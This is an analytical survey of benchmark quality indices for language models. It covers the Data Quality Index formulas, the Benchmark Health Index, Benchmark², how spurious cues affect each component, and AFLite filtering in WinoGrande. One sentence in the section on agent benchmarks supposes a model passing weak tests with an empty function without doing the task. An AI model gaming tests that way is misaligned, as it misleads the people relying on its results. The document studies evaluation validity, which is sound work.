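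The Data Quality Index (DQI) is modeled on the indices that engineers and regulators use for air, water, food and electric power. The limits in a water quality index depend on the use, since water fit for irrigation may be unfit for drinking or for making medicine. DQI likewise has adjustable thresholds, which could differ between, say, biomedical and everyday text.

### The seven components

| Component | What it measures | What raises the score | Reason given |
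|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Distinct words per item, and variation in sentence length | More distinct words, and lengths that vary within set limits | Repetition and uniform lengths make overfitting easy |
| Word and phrase frequency | How often each word, part of speech, two- or three-word phrase and whole sentence occurs | Even frequencies within set limits | Models memorise very common phrases and misunderstand rare ones |
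| Similarity between sentences | How many similar sentences each sentence has elsewhere in the dataset | Every sentence has a few, and the number varies little | Models need related examples, but an imbalance can bias them |
| Word similarity within a sentence | How alike a sentence's words are on average | An average close to a preset value | Very similar or very different words suggest noise |
| Similarity within an item | How alike premise and hypothesis are in meaning, length and wording | Moderate similarity that varies between items, few shared words, and length differences that are small on average but varied | Very similar pairs suggest entailment and very different ones suggest neutral |
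| Frequency per label | How words, phrases and length differences are spread across the labels | An even spread | A word tied to one label gives the answer away |
| Similarity between training and test items | How close each test item is to its nearest training item | A similarity close to a preset value | Near-copies leak answers, and very distant items are needlessly hard |

For NLI, these components break down into 20 parts and 133 terms. In a longer paper from the same year, Mishra and colleagues describe the choice of the seven properties as "purely based on our intuition". They then compared this choice with published findings on dataset bias, which supplied ideas for all the properties except word similarity within a sentence.

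### Three of the formulas

The vocabulary component is

C₁ = V/N + σ(s) × average of sgn[(s − a)(b − s)]

V is the number of distinct words, N is the number of items, s is the length of a sentence, σ is the standard deviation, and a and b are the limits of the acceptable range of lengths. The sign function, sgn, is +1 for a sentence inside the range and −1 for one outside it, so its average is close to 1 if nearly all sentences are inside.

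Mishra and colleagues applied the formulas to items that AFLite, an adversarial filter, had kept or removed. For the SNLI items it kept, the result was

1.8996 + 6.0409 × 0.9532 = 7.658

For the removed items, it was 0.6416 + 5.8135 × 0.9494 = 6.161. The average of 0.9532 means about 98% of sentences were inside the range. The number of distinct words per item accounts for 1.26 of the 1.50 gap between the two groups, and sentence length contributes very little.

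If more than half the sentences are outside the range, the average is negative, and more variation in length then lowers the score. The average was about −0.002 for SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. Its sentence lengths varied more than ten times as much as SNLI's, but because the average was so close to zero, the variation had almost no effect on the score.

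The component for frequency per label has four parts:

C₆ = Σ over labels (A + B + C) + D

- A = Σ over unit types [1/σ(ν/n) × Σ(g − ν)/n]
- B = N_label / (Σ|p − h| + 1)
- C = σ(|p − h|) / N_label
- D = Σ over unit types [n / (Σσ(r) + 1)]

The unit types are words, verbs, adjectives, nouns, adverbs, two-word phrases, three-word phrases and sentences. For each type, n is the number of different units, ν is how often a unit occurs and g is the highest acceptable frequency under one label. N_label is the number of items with a given label, and p and h are the lengths of an item's premise and hypothesis. In D, r is the number of times a unit occurs under a label, not counting the first occurrence, and σ(r) is the standard deviation of r across the labels.

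D comes closest to measuring a spurious cue. A word that appears 300 times under each of three labels has a σ(r) of 0. If the counts are 450, 225 and 225, σ(r) is 106, which increases the denominator and lowers the score.

The train-test component is

C₇ = N_test / (Σ|m − t| + 1)

Here m is the similarity between a test item and its nearest training item, and t is the preset target. If m differs from t by 0.1 for each of 100 test items, the score is 100 / (10 + 1), or 9.1. If m differs from t by 0.4 for each item, the score is 2.4.

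The index is a function of all seven components, DQI = f(C₁, …, C₇). Mishra and colleagues don't specify f, which they say depends on the task and dataset and needs experimental tuning.

### No total for any benchmark

Neither of the 2020 papers gives a single DQI value for a benchmark, so they don't rank SNLI, MNLI or any other pair of successive benchmarks. The longer paper treats the components one at a time and leaves their weights to future work. What the papers do report is separate component values for the items that AFLite kept and removed:

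| Component | SNLI, kept | SNLI, removed | MNLI, kept | MNLI, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 7.66 | 6.16 | 80.63 | 15.90 |
| Word and phrase frequency | 8,668 | 6,636 | 21,646 | 52,701 |
| Similarity between sentences | 9.41 | 10.39 | 334.2 | 312.5 |
| Word similarity within a sentence | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 |
| Similarity within an item | 24.60 | 24.14 | 34.22 | 33.80 |
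| Frequency per label | 557 | 320 | 274,000 | 1.53 × 10¹⁷ |
| Similarity between training and test items | 0.0031 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |

(Where the papers tried several thresholds for similarity between sentences or between training and test items, the table uses the lowest.)

Adding the components would not work, because their values range from ten-thousandths to thousands even within SNLI. For the kept SNLI items, the word and phrase frequency component would make up about 94% of the total, and three-word phrases account for about 85% of that component. The sum would therefore mostly measure how evenly three-word phrases occur. A usable f would have to rescale the components and then weight them, and the choice of weights could determine which of two benchmarks scored higher.

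The huge value for MNLI's removed items comes from dividing by a standard deviation of sentence frequencies that should be 0. AFLite removed only 60 neutral items and 240 contradictions, and no sentence occurred twice in either group, so all the frequencies were equal. Rounding error presumably made the standard deviation a tiny positive number instead. In theory, a dataset without repeated sentences would get an infinite score, however many cues it contained.

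MNLI scores higher than SNLI on six of the seven components, for both kept and removed items. The hypothesis-only tests also found weaker cues in MNLI, but these scores are weak confirmation of that result because the groups differ greatly in size and some of the gaps have little to do with cues. For example, MNLI's high vocabulary score for the kept items comes from a reported standard deviation of 104.65 in sentence length, compared with 6.04 in SNLI. MNLI's premises average 22 words, so the 104.65 must come from either a few extremely long texts or an error.

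The published numbers also don't always follow from the printed formulas. The SNLI totals for frequency per label, 557 for the kept items and 320 for the removed ones, can be reproduced only by omitting sentences, two-word phrases and three-word phrases from part A. Including them raises the totals to about 40,100 and 102,700, which reverses the order. The MNLI totals do include them.

The train-test values have a similar problem. Mishra and colleagues used samples of 100 test items. If similarities run from 0 to 1 and the target is 0.2, no item can be more than 0.8 from the target, so the formula can't give less than 100/81, or about 1.2, but the reported value is 0.0031. Code written from the formulas will probably give different numbers from those reported.

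### What disagreement with AFLite can show

Mishra and colleagues ran the comparison with AFLite on SNLI, MNLI, SQuAD 2.0 and the Story Cloze Task, in which a model picks the right ending for a short story. They expected the items AFLite kept to score higher on every part of the index.

On SNLI, the kept items did score higher for vocabulary and for word similarity within a sentence. They took the second result as a sign that AFLite captures noisy wording. Three other results did not match their expectations:

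- Similarity between sentences was better in the removed items.
- Premise and hypothesis were about equally similar in both groups.
- So were training and test items.

In each of these cases, they suggested that AFLite might be overlooking a kind of bias. But a faulty component of the index would also produce disagreement. If agreement counts in favour of the component and disagreement counts against AFLite, no result can count against the index.

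One formula was also changed after the results were known. Contrary to expectation, the frequencies of whole sentences were more even in the removed group. Mishra and colleagues then recalculated this term without dividing by the number of sentences, and the kept group scored better.

They also rated single items, using word overlap, word similarity and sentence length, and called AFLite's decision a misclassification wherever it differed from their rating:

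| Dataset | Kept items that DQI rated bad | Removed items that DQI rated good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 47.26% | 24.51% | 71.8% |
| MNLI | 28.60% | 27.30% | 55.9% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 50.47% | 50.15% | 100.6% |
| Story Cloze | 27.36% | 15.00% | 42.4% |

The last column helps check whether DQI's ratings are related to AFLite's decisions. If they were unrelated, DQI would rate the same share of items bad in both groups, and the two percentages would add up to 100%. They add up to almost exactly 100% on SQuAD 2.0, so the two methods agree no more often than chance predicts on that dataset. They agree more often than chance predicts on the others.

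These percentages measure disagreement between two methods, but they can't show which one was wrong. That would take a third measure, such as how often a hypothesis-only model trained on other items predicts the labels of the disputed ones.

The ratings also depend on thresholds that Mishra and colleagues set by hand using 0.01% of the data, which would be about 57 items for all of SNLI. A different threshold can change which group looks better. In Story Cloze, the kept group scores better on the term for similarity within an item at thresholds of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, but the removed group scores better at 0.6.

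### Smaller datasets score higher for vocabulary

The number of distinct words per item falls as a dataset grows, because later items mostly reuse words from earlier ones. In all four datasets, the smaller group had the higher figure, whether AFLite had kept it or removed it:

| Dataset | Items kept | Items removed | Distinct words per item, kept | Distinct words per item, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
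| SNLI | 3,248 | 16,752 | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| MNLI | 18,330 | 1,000 | 1.62 | 7.41 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 21,716 | 2,000 | 1.77 | 11.16 |
| Story Cloze | 5,136 | 1,600 | 3.30 | 4.77 |

In another test in the longer paper, Mishra and colleagues drew 100 items at random from those that AFLite had kept in the SNLI test set. The sample had 5.82 distinct words per item and a vocabulary component of 12.02, compared with 1.90 and 7.66 for the full kept group. A random sample has the same cues as the data it comes from, apart from chance variation, so the higher score can't mean better quality.

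Part D of the label component also depends on dataset size. If the dataset doubles while a writer's habits stay the same, the word with counts of 450, 225 and 225 will have counts of 900, 450 and 450, and its σ(r) will double from 106 to 212. The number of different words less than doubles, so the score falls even though the cue is equally strong.

Size may also explain a pattern that Mishra and colleagues attribute to artifacts. The kept group beat the removed group on the most parts of the index in SNLI, then in Story Cloze, MNLI and SQuAD 2.0, and they suggest that this is because the datasets contain progressively fewer artifacts. But the kept group was much smaller than the removed one in SNLI, about three times as large in Story Cloze, and 18 and 11 times as large in MNLI and SQuAD 2.0. Samples of equal size would have separated the two explanations. (In the longer paper, they did use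 equal samples for some of the similarity measures, to save computing time.)

### Most components ignore the labels

Only the component for frequency per label uses the official answers, so randomly shuffling the labels would leave the other six unchanged. Shuffling would destroy every cue and make the dataset worthless, since the official answers would no longer be right.

Suppose that premises and hypotheses in one dataset share many words only when the label is entailment, while in another they share the same number of words under every label. Word overlap helps in guessing the label only in the first dataset, but the component for similarity within an item gives both datasets the same score for overlap.

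Shuffling the labels would raise part D, because words would be spread more evenly across the labels. A high score for frequency per label is therefore a good sign only if the labels are correct. Mishra and colleagues deliberately left labelling errors out of the index, so someone has to check for them separately.

Like other methods that count single features, the label component also misses cues that depend on both sentences and lowers the score for words that express the label.

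### Rewriting SNLI

The longer paper describes a way to build datasets using the index. A crowdworker writes a hypothesis and sees a red, yellow or green signal for each component of the index, next to a question such as whether the item contributes new words. The worker can then revise the item, submit it anyway or use AutoFix, a program that replaces important words until the signal turns green. An analyst reviews the result and can send a weak item to TextFooler, an existing program that swaps words for synonyms until a model changes its answer.

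Mishra and colleagues tried the signals on twelve SNLI items, six that AFLite had kept and six that it had removed, and reported that the colours were right for 10 of the 12 on average. The published figures for word overlap don't support that rate. The cut-offs for red and green, 3.94 and 9.83, are exactly the averages of the six removed and the six kept items, so the test items also set the thresholds. Even so, only four of the removed items came out red, while only one of the kept items came out green and three came out red.

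A larger experiment tested whether rewritten items make models generalise better. The experimenters trained BERT and RoBERTa with different numbers of items that TextFooler had rewritten, and tested them on four sets:

| Model | Rewritten items | Ordinary test set | Stress Test | ANLI | Test set with rewritten items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 51.8% | 51.3% | 32.2% | 44.2% |
| BERT | 41,753 | 52.2% | 51.9% | 31.8% | 70.3% |
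| BERT | 162,766 | 51.3% | 52.3% | 32.0% | 72.3% |
| BERT | 204,787 | 49.3% | 53.6% | 31.2% | 73.5% |
| BERT | 289,160 | 50.8% | 53.3% | 31.3% | 75.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0 | 59.1% | 74.5% | 33.9% | 59.6% |
| RoBERTa | 41,753 | 58.6% | 73.7% | 33.6% | 52.4% |

(The Stress Test contains NLI items that probe known weaknesses, such as antonyms and numerical reasoning. The ordinary test set had only 1,623 items and was evidently a hard selection, since RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI in Nie and colleagues' tests.)

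The paper's abstract says that models trained on the renovated SNLI generalise better to other data, but RoBERTa's accuracy fell on all four test sets. BERT gained about 2 points on the Stress Test, more than chance in the selection of test items would explain. However, the table gives only one result per setting, so the gain might not recur in a second training run. On ANLI, both models stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing, whatever their training data.

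BERT's rise from 44.2% to 75.1% on the last set may only show that it learned to handle TextFooler's substitutions, because TextFooler generated both the new training items and many of the test items. RoBERTa's score on the same set fell by 7 points, so even that explanation is uncertain.

Wrong labels are a likely reason for the poor results. TextFooler is supposed to preserve meaning, but it changed "A family of three is at a beach" to "A family of four is at a beach" for a premise about a man, a woman and a child. The label remained entailment, although the new sentence contradicts the premise. Mishra and colleagues found many such cases and identified them as the root cause of RoBERTa's result.

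Even a clear improvement would not have shown that the index was useful, because TextFooler's rewriting alone could have caused it. To rule that out, the experimenters would have had to use TextFooler to rewrite both the low-scoring items and the same number of randomly chosen ones, then compare the improvements.

The paper also describes three versions of SNLI made with AutoFix, each harder than the last. After making the first, the researchers kept only the items that models got wrong, looked for the components that mattered most and tightened their acceptable ranges by 20%. They then repeated the process. However, keeping only the items that models get wrong makes a test harder with or without an index.

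### Later work and newer kinds of benchmark

Two years later, the same group, Mishra and colleagues, published a survey of benchmark quality. They described a metric for quality as underexplored and their survey as a first step towards one. Of the 68 parameters they collected, 28 concern links between words or phrases and labels, while only 2 concern similarity within an item and 3 concern similarity between training and test sets. The parameters also include partial-input tests and Niven and Kao's productivity and coverage, so the survey is broader than the 2020 formulas.

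In 2022, Mishra and Arunkumar also proposed a study of whether a small, high-quality dataset can replace a large one. The feedback interface became VAIDA, a tool that shows writers the quality of an item as they create it. Its designers tested it in a user study. VAIDA can work with measures other than DQI, so giving writers early feedback doesn't depend on whether DQI's formulas measure quality.

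Mishra and colleagues expect the formulas to carry over to other language tasks because they use general properties of text. For question answering, the question and answer would take the place of the premise and hypothesis. But the formulas compare word counts across a small set of labels, and a mathematics benchmark where each problem has its own numerical answer has no such set. The train-test component also needs a training set, which many current benchmarks don't have. Story Cloze has no value for this component because the experimenters had no training data.

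The index is even less suited to agent benchmarks, where a model works through a task in several steps, for example by editing files until a program passes its tests. If the tests accept an empty function, a model can score well without doing the task, and none of the seven components would detect this, however varied the wording of the instructions is.

### Using the components to compare two benchmarks

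The index is more useful as a list of separate checks than as a total. Its terms can reveal that hypotheses with one label are unusually long or that test items closely resemble training items, and they need no trained classifier. For two benchmarks with the same kind of items and labels, a comparison could go like this:

1. Draw random samples with the same number of items from both benchmarks, and the same number for each label. Repeat this several times to see how much the values vary.
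2. Set the thresholds before looking at the results, and use the same ones for both.
3. Report each term separately. Leave out any term with a standard deviation of 0 in its denominator.
4. Calculate part D with the real labels and again with the labels shuffled. Both calculations use the same text, so the gap between them reflects how strongly words go with labels.
5. Read the items responsible for a difference. If the nearest training item is almost identical to a test item, for example, check whether it gives away the answer.
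6. Run a partial-input test on the same samples.

If shuffling the labels barely changes part D but a hypothesis-only model scores well above chance, the cues probably lie in combinations of words. If shuffling changes part D a lot but the model scores near chance, the model's training may have failed.

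## Quality indices computed from model scores

Two newer indices rate a benchmark by the scores models get on it, not by its text as the Data Quality Index does. They can therefore cover almost any kind of benchmark, and both give totals for real benchmarks.

Both indices were designed to help people choose benchmarks, so it would be unfair to fault them for missing shortcuts. But someone who sees a successor benchmark get a better grade may conclude that it has fewer spurious cues, so it helps to know how a cue affects each part of the grade.

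### The Benchmark Health Index

In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the scores developers had reported for 117 models, all from 2025 or the first four months of 2026. They began with 416 benchmarks and kept 158, dropping any with scores for fewer than three models. Their index combines three components, each scored from 0 to 1.

Discrimination measures how well the benchmark separates models. It combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than a small threshold with the spread between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores. On MMLU-Pro, 75% of pairs differ by more than the threshold and the spread is 14 points. The published values imply weights of about 55% for the spread and 45% for the share of pairs in this component.

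The other two components give more weight to abler models, so they need an estimate of ability:

ability = W × [ln(1 + n) / ln(1 + N)]^(1/4)

W is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model wins on other benchmarks, with a tie counting as half a win. N is the number of other benchmarks (157), and n is how many of them have a score for this model. A model with scores on only 20 of them keeps 88% of its win rate. Zhu and colleagues always leave out the benchmark they are rating, so that its own scores can't influence the weights, but they keep closely related benchmarks. For example, the estimate for MMLU-Pro uses MMLU and MMLU-ProX, a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro that may well share its cues.

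Anti-saturation measures how much room for improvement remains:

- static part = 1 − the average score, with abler models counting more
- dynamic part = 1 − the average score that a linear trend predicts in 30 days
- anti-saturation = 0.8 × static part + 0.2 × dynamic part

Impact measures how widely a benchmark has been adopted. It is the square root of the share of all models' total ability that comes from models with a reported score on the benchmark. For example, the 47 models with a reported score on MMLU-Pro account for 33% of the total ability, so its impact is 0.57.

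A statistical rule called CRITIC sets the weights. It gives more weight to components that vary a lot between benchmarks and correlate little with the other components. The calculation doesn't include any judgement of what makes a benchmark good, so a bad component can get a large weight. A column of random numbers would get one, for example, because it would vary a lot and correlate little with the other components.

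The result is

index = 0.3263 × discrimination + 0.3574 × anti-saturation + 0.3163 × impact

and for MMLU-Pro this comes to

0.3263 × 0.4572 + 0.3574 × 0.1727 + 0.3163 × 0.5724 = 0.392

| Benchmark | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Index | Rank of 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 0.661 | 0.630 | 0.771 | 0.685 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.457 | 0.173 | 0.572 | 0.392 | 57 |
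| MMLU | 0.322 | 0.119 | 0.325 | 0.250 | 126 |
| GSM8K | 0.392 | 0.087 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 140 |
| HellaSwag | 0.440 | 0.084 | 0.126 | 0.213 | 142 |

MMLU-Pro's quality index is 0.142 higher than that of MMLU, the benchmark it succeeded. Impact accounts for 0.078 of the difference, discrimination for 0.044 and anti-saturation for 0.019. More than half of the difference therefore reflects which models have a reported score on MMLU-Pro, and only about an eighth reflects extra headroom.

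HellaSwag ranks low because models score near the ceiling and few developers still report it. Its discrimination is almost the same as MMLU-Pro's. A trained probe can answer most HellaSwag items without the question, but the benchmark's low rank doesn't show that the index detects such cues.

### What the stability checks test

Zhu and colleagues tested whether different choices would change the benchmark ranking. They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Varying the threshold for a difference between two models left the correlation at 0.96 or higher, and removing 60% of the models at random left it at 0.93. When they added 16 models and recalculated everything in June 2026, the benchmarks common to both versions kept nearly the same order (0.98), although three of the top ten changed.

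They also removed one component at a time:

| Component removed | Average change in rank | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 15.5 places | 49 places |
| Anti-saturation | 16.2 places | 82 places |
| Impact | 11.3 places | 66 places |

So the ranking depends on all three components but not much on the technical settings. None of these checks compares the ranking with an independent measure of quality. In the closest test, seven benchmarks widely regarded as exhausted averaged 0.225 on the index, and five in current use averaged 0.605. But benchmarks were called exhausted partly because of ceiling effects and compressed scores, and the five in current use were chosen because developers still report them. The index measures all of these things, so the exhausted group was almost certain to score lower. Zhu and colleagues claim only "face validity" for this result, meaning that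 the index gives plausible answers.

Ranks based on few models should be treated with particular caution. SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming jobs, ranks second of the 158 benchmarks based on results from three models. Its score also has no fixed maximum, so the method sets the best result to 80 out of 100, which guarantees some headroom.

Some published values of the index don't follow from the printed formula. A pair of models is supposed to pass if their scores differ by more than 2% of the range between the best and worst scores. The best and worst models differ by the whole range, so at least one pair must pass unless all the scores are equal. Yet the published share of passing pairs is 0 for EgoSchema, a video benchmark with three models whose scores differ slightly. The calculation may have used a fixed threshold instead, such as two points.

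### Benchmark²

The second index uses new test runs instead of developers' reports. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, ran 11 models on 15 benchmarks in mathematics, general reasoning, and knowledge and understanding. The models come from four families, each with two or three sizes. The index has three measures:

- Ranking consistency is the average agreement between the benchmark's ranking of the models and the rankings from other benchmarks in the same domain. The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.
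- Discriminability = (standard deviation of the scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than two points apart).
- Capability alignment = e^(−12 × inversion rate). An inversion occurs when a smaller model answers an item correctly and a larger one from the same family gets it wrong. An inversion rate of 5% gives an alignment of 0.55, and 10% gives 0.30.

The total is

0.3 × (ranking consistency + 1) / 2 + 0.3 × discriminability + 0.4 × capability alignment

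Here are eight of the 15 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ranking consistency | Discriminability | Capability alignment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| OmniMath (olympiad mathematics) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ARC (school science) | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
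| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

AIME 2024, which ranks first, has only 30 questions. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so any difference between two models counts as meaningful. The 95% confidence interval for the benchmark's discriminability is 0.54 to 1.19.

MMLU-Pro ranks second to last, but its alignment of 0.36 looks like an error. Qian and colleagues also report alignment for each model family, and on MMLU-Pro these values range from 0.51 to 0.57. Pooling the families can't produce a value outside that range. With an alignment of 0.54, MMLU-Pro's total score would be 0.58, and it would tie for sixth place.

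The two indices can disagree sharply. *Benchmark²* ranks ARC fourth of 15, whereas the Benchmark Health Index ranks ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, 155th of 158. Both rankings make sense for the models each index used. ARC separates a model with 1.5 billion parameters from one with 32 billion, and larger models rarely miss questions that smaller ones get right. The strongest recent models answer nearly every question correctly, so the test can no longer separate them.

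### Keeping 35% of the items

Qian and colleagues also used their measures to shorten the benchmarks. They kept about 35% of the items, choosing those with few inversions and large differences between models. The shortened benchmarks ranked the models much as the full ones did, with a τ of 0.93.

Random selection gave 0.91 ± 0.04, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. The real gains were in the stability of rankings across repeated samples of items (0.69, compared with 0.59 for random selection) and in discriminability, which rose from 0.34 to 0.47.

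On the shortened benchmarks, larger models' scores rose and the smallest models' scores mostly fell. Qian and colleagues take this as confirmation that the chosen items are better at telling models apart, but they had used the same models to choose items for this property. Their test on three models not used in the selection is better evidence. In that test, the gap between the 32-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions grew from 17 points to 28.

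This kind of selection can favor items that models solve with shortcuts. If larger models exploit a cue better than smaller ones, items with the cue will show large differences and few inversions. The procedure will tend to keep them, so the shortened benchmark may contain a higher proportion of them than the original.

### How a spurious cue changes each component

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes a model's score as the sum of its true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. Spurious cues and contamination add to the bias. Measures of discrimination mostly test whether differences between models are large relative to the noise, but biased scores can also separate models very clearly.

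The effect of a cue depends on who exploits it:

| Component | All models exploit the cue equally | Stronger models exploit it better |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Falls | Can rise |
| Anti-saturation | Falls | Falls |
| Impact | No direct effect | No direct effect |
| Ranking consistency | No change | Can rise if other benchmarks share the cue |
| Discriminability | Falls | Can rise |
| Capability alignment | Rises | Rises |

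Suppose two models would score 60% and 50% on a benchmark without cues. If both can use a cue to answer 30% of the items correctly, they score 72% and 65%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7. If the stronger model can use the cue on 30% of the items and the weaker one on only 10%, they score 72% and 55%, and the gap grows to 17 points. The second case is realistic, since RoBERTa found more cues in MNLI's hypotheses than older classifiers did.

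Anti-saturation is the only component that falls in both cases. If models average 40% without the cue and 58% with it, the static part drops from 0.60 to 0.42. But it would drop just as far if the models had reached 58% by learning the intended task. Zhu and colleagues overlook this when they treat the low value for C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, as a sign of significant leakage into training data. Leakage could explain the low value, but the models may also know the material.

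Wrong official answers raise anti-saturation. If 20% of the answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 80%, so the benchmark appears to have headroom even though greater ability can't raise the score further. Adding answer options also raises anti-saturation, because the index doesn't correct for guessing. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest scores 85% with four options and 82% with ten. MMLU-Pro scores only about 5 points higher than MMLU on this component, so fewer lucky guesses could account for a good part of the difference.

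Cues raise capability alignment because they replace lucky guesses. Suppose a larger and a smaller model both know the answers to half the items and guess among four options on the rest. On a guessed item, the larger model fails and the smaller one succeeds with probability 3/4 × 1/4, or about 19%, so the inversion rate over all items is 9.4% and alignment is 0.32. If a cue gives both models the answers to 30% of the items, the inversion rate falls to 6.6% and alignment rises to 0.45. Alignment is more useful for finding wrong labels, because a strong model loses the point for a correct answer while a weak one may pick the official answer by luck.

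A successor benchmark can score lower on ranking consistency because it removed a cue. If four other benchmarks still share that cue, the successor may rank the models differently from them. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found evidence that agreement can have causes other than a shared skill. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format or task structure agreed more than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. When BBQ, a test of social bias, was scored by accuracy, its rankings agreed more with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks.

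They also found that benchmarks for different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as much as benchmarks for the same capability. Similarly, the scores that Qian and colleagues published for 11 models give MMLU-Pro an average τ of 0.85 with the other four benchmarks in its own domain and 0.80 with the five in general reasoning. (Qian and colleagues report 0.65 for the first figure, which doesn't follow from those scores.) Much of the agreement may therefore come from some models being better at nearly everything. An index would be more informative if it reported agreement both within and across domains.

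A widely adopted benchmark is not necessarily valid. Developers may report a benchmark because it is good, because their competitors report it, or because their model does well on it. Zhu and colleagues mention selective reporting as a reason for building the index. They also say that its values are relative signals and don't replace close study of individual benchmarks.

### Checklists and expert reviews

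Experts can consider whether a benchmark's items require the intended task, which no calculation on scores can determine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles from leading conferences, concerns construct validity, which is whether doing well on a benchmark indicates the ability it is meant to measure. The review ends with a checklist for makers of new benchmarks. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), the review found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

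*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices covering a benchmark's whole life cycle, and found large differences in quality. Most did not report whether differences in results were statistically significant, and most did not make the results easy to reproduce.

Reuel and colleagues apply the same criteria to every benchmark and publish the assessments in a repository, so readers can compare two benchmarks practice by practice. A checklist can record that the makers of a benchmark looked for cues, but only a partial-input test can measure how far above chance a model can score with those that remain. Good documentation also can't protect against a cue that nobody thought of. Two experts who apply the same formula to the same scores should get the same index, even if they disagree about whether an item tests the intended task.

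### A report card instead of one number

The natural remedy is to report each kind of evidence separately. For MMLU and its successor, part of such a card could look like this:

| Measurement | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of ten models, chance-corrected | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy of a trained probe that sees only the options, chance-corrected | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Items flagged as having more than one correct option | 10% | 22% |
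| Model pairs with clearly different scores | 61% | 75% |
| Anti-saturation | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Models with a reported score, out of 117 | 21 | 47 |

(Balepur and colleagues supplied the first and third rows, Chandak and colleagues the second, and Zhu and colleagues the rest.)

A complete card would also need expert judgments on whether sampled items test the intended task, a check for contamination, and a margin of error for each figure. It should list the models used to compute each row, since using different models could change most of the values.

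MMLU-Pro separates models better and has more headroom and wider adoption. It also has more ambiguous items, and a trained model can answer more of them all without reading the questions. The Benchmark Health Index averages the three strengths and has no term for either weakness, so MMLU-Pro's grade goes up. Adding a term for cues would not solve the problem, because in any average a high score on one term can offset a low score on another. In the present index, a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.8, an anti-saturation of 0.5 and an impact of 0.6 would get 0.63 and rank second of the 158, even if cues gave away the answers to half its items.

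The right trade-off also depends on what the benchmark is for. A developer who wants to know which of two versions of a model is better may accept some cues, as long as both versions exploit them equally. Someone who wants to claim that a model knows university-level chemistry can't accept them, however well the test separates models. Ulurmak and Kurban similarly recommend that safety evaluations keep capability, robustness and disclosure separate instead of merging them into a single safety score.

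## Building a successor benchmark with fewer cues

Makers who know that a benchmark contains spurious cues can build its successor in three ways:

- Filtering removes the items that a model predicts too easily.
- Balancing adds or selects items so that a cue goes equally often with each answer. In the first version of VQA, a benchmark of questions about images, "2" was the right answer to 39% of the questions that began with "how many", as Nie and colleagues note. The second version pairs questions with similar images that have different answers.
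- Adversarial collection has people write new items until a current model gets one wrong.

All three usually lower models' scores. The drop may come partly from the missing cues and partly from how the makers selected the items.

### Filtering with AFLite

The Winograd Schema Challenge is a set of 273 expert-written questions that test common sense. In one question, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the model must decide what "it" refers to. A paired question replaces "large" with "small", which changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. By 2019, models were scoring about 90% on a variant of the challenge.

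Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, built a larger successor. Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 questions in twin pairs, and about 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. The researchers then applied a new filter, AFLite:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, and discard those questions.
2. Use this model to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
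3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers on the embeddings, each on a different random 10,000 questions. Each classifier then predicts the answers to the questions it didn't train on.
4. Give every question a score, the share of these predictions that were correct. At the start, about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for any given question. If 45 of them are right, its score is 0.90.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as these are at least 0.75.
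6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 500 questions reach 0.75 or fewer than 10,000 questions remain.

AFLite kept 12,282 questions. One of the questions it removed describes a monkey that loved the balls but ignored the blocks "because he found them exciting". A model can answer it by matching one positive word ("loved") with another ("exciting"). Counting single words would not reveal this pattern. But people who understand the sentence make much the same connection, so the cue may not be spurious.

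Sakaguchi and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to check how well the embeddings still separated the two answers. It fell from 2.53 to 0.12 with AFLite, to 2.42 with a PMI-based filter and to 2.51 with random removal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because AFLite had selected questions using the same embeddings.

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test questions, and people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa saw only the words next to the blank it had to fill, it scored 50.0%, which is chance.

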